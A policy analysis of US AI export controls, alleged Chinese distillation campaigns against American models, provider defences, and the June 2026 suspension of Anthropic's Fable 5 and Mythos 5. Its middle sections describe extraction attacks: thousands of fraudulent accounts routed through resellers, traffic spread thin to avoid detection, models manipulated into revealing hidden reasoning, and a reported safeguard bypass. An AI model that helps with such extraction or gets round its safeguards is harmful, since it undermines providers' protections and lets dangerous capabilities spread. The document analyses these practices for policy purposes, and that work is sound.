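The licence requirement for the five named countries applies to every local buyer, including hospitals and universities with no Chinese customers. An American cloud company in Johor is exempt, so it can expand more easily than a Malaysian competitor there. BIS complained in 2025 that the Diffusion Rule damaged relations by treating friendly countries as second-tier, and the new rule treats a smaller number of them in a similar way. BIS also warned that it might respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system.

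So far the governments concerned have reacted cautiously. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that in late November Malaysia was preparing an advisory for data-centre operators, after the United States targeted entities there, and Singapore was reviewing the rule. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Malaysia and Singapore will probably cooperate for now because they need American chips for an industry they have encouraged. The satellite rules of 1999 suggest the longer-term risk that foreign companies will start to advertise products free of American controls.

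### The limits of legal reach

Controlling a service through its chips has the advantage of not needing a new law from Congress. It also means that the rule applies only when an American-controlled chip is exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. The rule would not cover a data centre that ran entirely on Chinese chips. It also seems not to cover a data centre in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese company, because those chips never leave the country. A separate proposal from 2024 would make American cloud providers verify who their foreign customers are, but verification alone would not stop those customers from renting chips.

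BIS also made claims in the rule about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers had been lawful. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". Companies had relied for years on the published advice that cloud computing was not an export. If BIS now penalises them for services provided then, a court may have to decide how much legal weight an advisory opinion carries. The Remote Access Security Act would give future controls a stronger legal basis, since BIS could regulate remote access without having to identify a transfer of chips.

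The law is even less settled for hosted AI models. A Chinese company that sends requests to an American model also uses somebody else's chips, though it cannot choose what they run. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access to computing power, and a lawyer could argue that very heavy use of a model hosted in Singapore counts. But the rule's stated aim is to stop Chinese companies from training and running their own advanced models, and a company that buys a model's answers does neither unless it uses them as training data.

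## Copying American models through their APIs

A Chinese developer that cannot buy or rent enough chips can make do with fewer by training on the outputs of another developer's model. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, through accounts they were not allowed to hold. There is good evidence that the copying happened but very little on how much it helped, though officials often talk as if proof of the copying also showed how much it helped.

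### How one model learns from another

A language model reads and writes in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next and picks one. In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers developed in 2015, a "student" model is trained to match all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. If the teacher gives token *i* the probability *p*<sub>i</sub> and the student gives it *q*<sub>i</sub>, training adjusts the student to minimise −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log *q*<sub>i</sub>, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

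Customers of an API usually see only the tokens the teacher chose. A student can still learn by minimising −log *q*<sub>k</sub> for each chosen token *k*, where *q*<sub>k</sub> is the probability the student gives that token. Averaged over many answers, this equals the loss computed from the teacher's full probabilities, so an outsider can make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more text.

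The developer starts with a student model that has already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. The developer writes prompts in the area it wants to improve, sends them to the teacher model, discards the answers it can tell are wrong, and trains the student on the rest. The teacher can also mark answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. This requires a large supply of tasks and a reliable way to mark them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers asking a stronger model to mark answers and explain its criteria, or to correct a piece of reasoning.

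The most valuable text for training a student model is the teacher model's reasoning, which it writes out before it answers. Providers mostly hide this reasoning and show customers a summary. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and those trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

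The student model never receives the teacher model's weights, design or training recipe. It learns only from the answers its developer collects, so 10 million coding answers will make it better at programming but won't give it the teacher's knowledge of chemistry.

### How much capability transfers

In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford trained an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 27 to 50 per cent, and its score on a set of PhD-level science questions rose from 49 to 57 per cent.

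DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in its paper on R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone and another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. On the AIME, the first copy scored 47 per cent, the distilled copy 73 per cent and R1 itself 80 per cent. Distillation therefore brought the small model close to R1's score on this test, and much closer than reinforcement learning did. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could use all of its reasoning, which an outside customer normally cannot.

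*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023), an older study, is less encouraging for would-be copiers. It tested small open models trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models were about as good as ChatGPT, but tests of knowledge and problem-solving showed little improvement on tasks that the training data did not cover. The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. The study concluded that starting from a better model would help more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

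These results are compatible. Qwen had already learned a lot of mathematics before it was trained on Gemini's solutions, and 1,000 examples seem to have taught it to use that knowledge. A weaker model had less knowledge to use. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, adds in *AI Distillation Attacks* that a teacher model's answers can interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned, and do not always improve the student.

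The dispute over China concerns a harder case than any of these experiments tested. In that case, a laboratory already near the frontier trains on answers from a slightly better model whose reasoning is mostly hidden, and also does its own reinforcement learning. Outsiders cannot compare the results of such training with and without those answers, and a laboratory that could has no reason to publish the comparison.

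### The campaigns

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using its Claude models to train their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its reply, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. It attributes more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, on similar subjects and image analysis.

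DeepSeek made only about 150,000 requests, but it chose them carefully. In some, it had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. In others, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, or to rewrite answers to politically sensitive questions so they would pass Chinese censorship.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

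In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Google has described a smaller case, involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database.

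None of these developers could have bought Claude openly, because Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Many requests came through proxy services (Chinese users call them transfer stations) that resell American models and hide who is asking. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them, and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Transfer stations are an ordinary way to reach a blocked service, so a request that arrives through one does not by itself show that the sender is training a model.

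The Alibaba figures suggest why such campaigns are hard to spot. The 28.8 million exchanges were spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, or about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer might send. Anthropic found the pattern by looking across accounts, where thousands of slightly different prompts all targeted the same narrow skill.

In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI endorsed the accusations and added to them in a joint advisory (2026) on the Chinese campaigns. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and lists the American models that each one used. The agencies say the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

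They also report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and improve its own software. Claude therefore helped MiniMax's staff with their programming, as well as supplying examples for MiniMax's model to learn from.

### How good the evidence is

The counts come from Anthropic, which alone can see its logs and has a commercial interest in stopping cheaper competitors. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* adds the February and June figures to get 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, but describes them as allegations that nobody has independently verified. The logs also don't show which answers were used in training. Some would have failed the developer's checks, and some of the traffic was probably its staff using Claude for their work.

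The attribution seems better supported than the counts, at least for the February cases. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms. Toner, who has no product to protect, told senators there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. OpenAI's case against Moonshot is weaker. OpenAI linked part of the July campaign to people associated with the company but, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, gave no hard evidence for the link.

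Alibaba did not immediately respond to reporters about the June letter. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge during peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, which contain plenty of text written by other AI systems.

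China's Commerce Ministry replied to the advisory on 9 September, calling the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry is right about the technique. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. But the ministry did not address the fake accounts, which are the stronger part of the American complaint.

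### What 16 million exchanges cost

If each exchange contained a 1,000-token request and a 3,000-token answer, and the developer paid the 2025 list price of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received, each exchange would cost 4.8 cents, with 0.3 cents for the request and 4.5 cents for the answer.

| Developer | Exchanges Anthropic counted | Tokens of answers | Cost at list price |
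|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.45 billion | $7,200 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 10 billion | $163,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 39 billion | $624,000 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 86 billion | $1.4 million |

The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report would have cost about $770,000. Requests that include long computer programs cost more, and at 20,000 tokens per request the total would be about $1.7 million. The real bills may have been lower, since the advisory describes teams of Chinese developers sharing subscriptions bought in bulk.

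Either figure is well under one per cent of the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train a leading model, and a still smaller share of the $18 billion or more that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent on computing for research since 2024, according to Epoch AI figures cited by IAPS. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that China can "distill and steal" for 5 to 10 per cent of what the Americans spend. Most of that money would pay for the chips and staff a Chinese developer needs to train the student model, and very little would go on buying answers from American models.

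In the advisory, the agencies call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. But by this estimate, the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would add only $7,200 at list price. DeepSeek may have bought far more from other providers, and the answers were surely worth more to it than it paid. Even without distillation, the $5.6 million figure is incomplete because it covers only the final training run.

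DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens before any fine-tuning, about 300 times as many as the 48 billion tokens of answers in the example. Distillation on this scale cannot replace the main training run, which needs the most chips. It can improve the training that follows, and the Stanford experiment suggests that even a small amount of well-chosen text can help a lot at that stage.

### Whether copying drives Chinese progress

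The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party similarly found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

Others who favour action against the copying think this goes too far. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) supports sanctions on developers that use mass fraud, but expects that ending distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. He credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot independently developed its method of coordinating many AI agents. Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

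The advisory's own lists give some reason for caution. It says that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data from 12 American models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the 12 came out later:

| Model in the advisory's DeepSeek list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 |
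| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match any OpenAI product name. DeepSeek kept updating both of its models under the same names during 2025, so the agencies may mean the later versions. That would explain most of the list, but would also mean most of the named models contributed nothing to the version of R1 that alarmed Washington in January 2025. Even then, the dates don't quite fit, because the agencies say this distillation ended in mid-2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released at the end of September.

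The Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use and adapt. Training on its answers doesn't require fake accounts or break geographic restrictions. Its inclusion suggests that the agencies counted all use of American models, whether or not anyone had cheated to get access.

The case that got the most attention in 2026 was Kimi K3. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build it, according to Johnson (2026), *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. The advisory repeats the charge and specifies Fable 5. In this case the dates only just allow it. Toner's testimony of 22 April still gave Claude 4.7 as Anthropic's example of a frontier model, so Fable 5 probably went on sale after that. On 12 June Anthropic suspended customers'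 access to its latest models on a government order, according to The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. K3 was out by the time Kratsios spoke.

Moonshot would therefore have had access to Fable 5 for at most about seven weeks before the suspension, and no more than three months passed between Fable 5's launch and K3's. DeepSeek-V3's final training run alone took roughly two months. Moonshot had probably finished most of K3's main training before it saw any answers from Fable 5, and could have used them only to fine-tune K3. That might still have helped considerably, since models learn much of their skill at coding and at long tasks with tools during fine-tuning.

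DeepSeek is also an awkward example for the advisory because, as Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, DeepSeek made far fewer requests to Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did, yet is among China's strongest developers. If copied answers drove progress, one would expect the heaviest copier to lead. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek may have relied on OpenAI's models instead, and OpenAI has published no equivalent count.

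Changes in the gap between the best American and Chinese models do not match the timing of the copying well either. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 tests into one score. SCSP, reading Epoch's chart, puts the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before the copying campaigns, which the advisory dates from late 2024, and the gap widened in 2025 while they were growing. By summer 2026 it was five points, with Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158.

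None of this shows that distillation had little effect. The gap might have widened further in 2025 without it, and a gap measured just after a big American release always looks larger than one measured just after a Chinese release. SCSP itself warns that convergence does not establish causation. American chip controls were also tightening during this period, which would have widened the gap. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, and distillation may be one reason the lag did not grow as chips became scarcer.

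Most likely, distillation saves a capable laboratory some months and a lot of expensive data work in particular skills, especially coding and tool use. It does much less for a developer without a strong model of its own. This explanation fits the experiments and the small volumes of text, and it allows that Chinese engineering also contributed, which the advisory hardly does.

Copying affects proliferation even if it saves only a few months, because most of the accused companies publish their models' weights. A skill that Anthropic offers only to customers it accepts can pass to a Chinese model, and then to anyone who downloads that model, usually without the safeguards. Coding ability overlaps heavily with hacking ability. The House committees report that the newest open model from Zhipu, which the advisory calls Z.AI, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos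 Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that nobody can still assume China is six months behind in hacking. In the British government's tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, so the two estimates differ less than the committees' wording suggests.

### Defences and honest customers

Providers can try to catch distillers, make their answers less useful to copy, or pool what they know about the accounts involved. All three have drawbacks for people who are not copying anything.

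Anthropic has built software that looks for patterns of distillation and tightened its checks on the education, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters used most. The advisory recommends watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for heavy traffic on cheap subscriptions. Those signs also fit a start-up whose product has just become popular.

Detection is harder still because distillers are rare. Suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of distillers but wrongly flags one per cent of everybody else. Among a million accounts, it would catch 900 distillers and flag 9,990 honest customers, or about 11 for each distiller caught. A provider can reduce these errors by examining accounts in groups, but it then has to treat people as suspects because their traffic resembles somebody else's or passes through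 the same reseller.

The agencies also advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. A distiller may not notice until the student model performs worse than expected. But this defence can also harm honest customers who are flagged by mistake. A customer whose account is closed knows about it and can complain, whereas one who gets slightly worse code may put it into a product. With 11 false alarms for every real one, most of the altered answers would go to honest customers.

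Hiding a model's reasoning affects every customer, though each one loses less. In OpenAI's internal tests, attacks recovered hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's software now scans what the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning, and discards the hidden reasoning if a user edits an earlier part of the conversation. O'Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them. When an AI agent starts to go wrong during a long task, the first sign is often in its reasoning, and a customer who cannot see it may find out only after the agent has deleted something.

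When a campaign's requests are spread over several companies and cloud platforms, no single provider sees all of them, so sharing data between firms may be the most useful defence. Sharing data might also expose competitors to antitrust claims if they agree on whom to refuse. Sokhansanj suggests that the government issue guidance to protect such cooperation. The existing exemption for sharing information about cyber threats was a weak basis for this cooperation because Congress had extended the exemption only to 30 September 2026.

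### Washington's response

The White House first set out a policy on 23 April 2026, when Kratsios sent the heads of federal agencies a memorandum accusing actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the government would share what it knew with American AI companies, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Lawfare's commentators doubted that any of this would frighten Chinese laboratories.

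In the same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, without opposition. The bill would have the government publish a list of distillation attackers and would allow sanctions on them. Critics say it relies too much on breaches of a provider's terms of service, private contracts that companies can rewrite whenever they like, and requires too little evidence before naming someone. They propose limiting it to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). Congress had still not passed the bill on 15 November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

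A more modest bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October. Sponsored by Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack, which is difficult because open-model developers routinely distil one another's models.

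Existing law is poorly suited to stopping distillation. Copyright doesn't help, because distillation copies none of the provider's code, and American law protects an AI system's output only when a human contributed enough to it. Patents don't help either, because learning from a model's answers doesn't by itself use a patented method. Sokhansanj thinks trade-secret claims would probably fail too, because the law protects only information that its owner keeps secret, and a provider gives ordinary answers to anyone with an account.

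He said the case would be different, though, if distillers could get at reasoning that the provider withholds. In July 2026 he saw no evidence that they could, but OpenAI's September disclosure describes them doing so. A trade-secret claim over protected reasoning now looks much stronger than one over answers, provided that OpenAI can prove who took the reasoning.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, is more promising. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough to violate it, but returning under a false name after a provider has cut off access might be. The people involved are mostly in China, though, where an American indictment has little practical effect.

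That leaves trade measures. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. Just Security proposes escalating in three steps. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List. The president would then create a sanctions programme aimed at executives and proxy operators. Finally, the government would cut the laboratories off from the American financial system. Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has before. In mid-November Hansen was still calling for the Entity List designations.

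It is unclear how much adding a laboratory to the Entity List would change. Export controls do not cover distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune, and the list restricts what American suppliers may send to a company. A listing would cut a laboratory off from advanced chips that the government might otherwise have licensed since January, but it would not stop the laboratory from buying a model's answers through a transfer station, because those requests already break the provider's rules and arrive under somebody else's name. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025. By mid-2026, according to the advisory, it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, and in September it had the most capable open-weight hacking model that American government testers had seen.

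## The June 2026 order against foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government required a licence before any foreigner, anywhere, could use two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was a much broader measure than blacklisting Chinese laboratories. Anthropic could not tell its foreign customers from its American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model.

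### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters blocked requests that looked like hacking, including many harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval for the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

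On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, without first publishing a rule for comment. Lutnick required a licence to send Fable 5 or Mythos 5 abroad or to release either model to a foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic said that other public models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could already do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

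Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, but left its older models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

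Anthropic and the administration disagreed about what led to the order. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and used export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. They were already on bad terms. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order.

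Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. That makes it harder to believe that technical concerns fully explain the order. But on 26 June OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

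### The way back

On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Four days later two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent him a letter asking for his evidence. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities and what it would take for him to rescind the order (Representative Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

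Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June. The company no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

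On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only partially. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer it abroad, but was still coordinating with the government on when its other Glasswing partners, some of them foreign, would get the model back.

Lutnick's public explanation was vague. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The visible technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable 5. Anthropic says it blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic added that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, had examined both the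 new safeguards and those in place when Lutnick sent his first letter, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also committed to give government testers earlier and wider access to important new models and their safeguards, tell the government quickly about serious misuse, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry. In the letter lifting the controls, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to work on protocols for "future models", which extended the arrangement beyond the two models in the order. He reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

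Anthropic also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a safeguard failure is. The scale uses four criteria: how much the failure adds to what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. It would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides were arguing mostly about the first criterion.

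### Use or extraction

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, which is a worry about use rather than distillation.

The way the dispute ended also suggests that the government was more worried about how people would use the models than about copying or theft. The new classifier limits what customers can ask about security, but it would not stop a developer from collecting millions of ordinary coding answers to train its own model. Anthropic's older models, which Chinese developers had already been copying, stayed on sale throughout. The letter of 26 June also readmitted Anthropic's foreign employees, the only foreigners likely to work directly with the weights, whereas a government mainly afraid of theft would probably have kept them out longest.

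The shutdown interrupted any distillation of Fable 5, but the dates suggest it achieved little. The model was on sale for three days before the order and for three weeks between its return and 22 July, when the White House accused Moonshot of copying it. If the accusation is right, Moonshot either worked extremely fast in June or copied the model after the government lifted the order.

The order could delay a foreign agency's use of Fable 5 by at most 18 days, because the model then went back on sale. A longer ban would have delayed the agency longer, but only for abilities it could not get elsewhere. If Anthropic was right about Kimi K2.7, the open-weight lag *S* was already zero for the ability in the Amazon report, so withholding Fable 5 would not have delayed the agency's use of that ability. Lutnick's fear makes more sense if he was thinking of a more complete failure of the safeguards,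 because without them Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release.

### Does an answer count as an export?

Suppose a Canadian engineer asks Fable 5 to fix a program, once from an office in Toronto and once on a work trip to Seattle. The order is lawful only if each request involves an export that the Commerce Department can control.

Under the first definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, an export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. When an engineer in Toronto sends a prompt, the model stays on Anthropic's machines and only the answer leaves the United States. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

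When the engineer writes from Seattle, nothing crosses a border, so the government has to rely on the deemed export rule. Under that rule, releasing technology or source code to the engineer would count as an export to Canada, their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule covers any "foreign person", roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. It exists because an engineer can learn a design in an American laboratory and take that knowledge home.

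The legal question then depends on the meaning of "release". Under the regulations, a company releases technology when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals the technology, or when the two exchange it in speech or writing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) narrowed this when it rewrote its definitions, explaining that briefly seeing a piece of equipment is not necessarily a release and that "theoretical or potential access" is not one, because it reveals nothing. The Bureau also confirmed that it does not control services as such, with narrow exceptions such as help with missiles and biological or chemical weapons.

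Both requests give the engineer a repaired program, not the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model. BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 to 2014 on cloud computing support that reading. So does the Remote Access Security Act, since Congress would have little reason to consider giving BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it.

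The arms regulations used against Hughes and Loral would not have helped the government much either, because a defence service must relate directly to a listed military item, and fixing an ordinary program does not.

### The government's two grounds

One of the two powers Lutnick cited comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the president must run a regular process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments to identify the technologies this power covers. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process, and given the public notice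 they believed the law required, before it wrote to Anthropic.

Lutnick's other ground was a regulation on military intelligence. It allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell a company that it needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a country under a broad American embargo. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement was close to a ban. BIS defines the forbidden uses narrowly, as developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of an intelligence unit. Searching for software flaws fits this definition only if the resulting attack code is itself on one of the military lists, and Lutnick did not explain which uses he had in mind.

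The regulation names particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner in the world. Law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a worldwide requirement on these grounds as unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave the fear of military use some basis in fact. The wide scope has a reasonable defence, since the rule covers agents of those services "wherever located" and a Russian officer would be unlikely to open an account from Moscow in his own name. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to justify the ban as this kind of precaution, which would require showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

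Even a real risk of diversion would not settle the matter, because both powers apply only to things that the export laws cover. Commerce could have meant any of three:

| What Commerce controls | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them | Ordinary customers never receive the weights |
| Particular answers | Foreigners who receive controlled technical information | Lutnick's letter did not name any answers or the controlled items they would help with |
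| Any use of the model | Every foreign customer | BIS had long treated hosted software as a service that it does not control |

The weights are the easiest to defend as technology, but the government was not then enforcing ECCN 4E091, the control list's entry for them. Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and any access to them, which departs furthest from the government's earlier practice.

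### Distillation and object code

Commerce has not published its full legal reasoning, so outside lawyers have had to guess how it would defend the claim that giving someone access to a model counts as releasing its technology. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Commerce would point to distillation. If customers can collect enough of a model's answers to train a copy, letting them query it could amount to handing over the technology. Anthropic has been the most vocal in warning about distillation, so it would have been awkward for the company to argue the opposite.

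The essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, a translation that people mostly cannot read. A determined engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, but under the regulations, giving a foreigner object code inside the United States is still not a deemed export. The essay argues that a model's answers likewise should not count as a release just because someone could use them for distillation.

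This is a good argument, and the comparison is generous to the government. Someone who reverse-engineers object code gets a program that behaves like the original, whereas a distiller gets a different model with some of the original's skills. But the argument only helps the engineer in Seattle. Sending object code from the United States to Toronto is an ordinary export, so Anthropic would still need to argue separately that it sends no software to Toronto at all.

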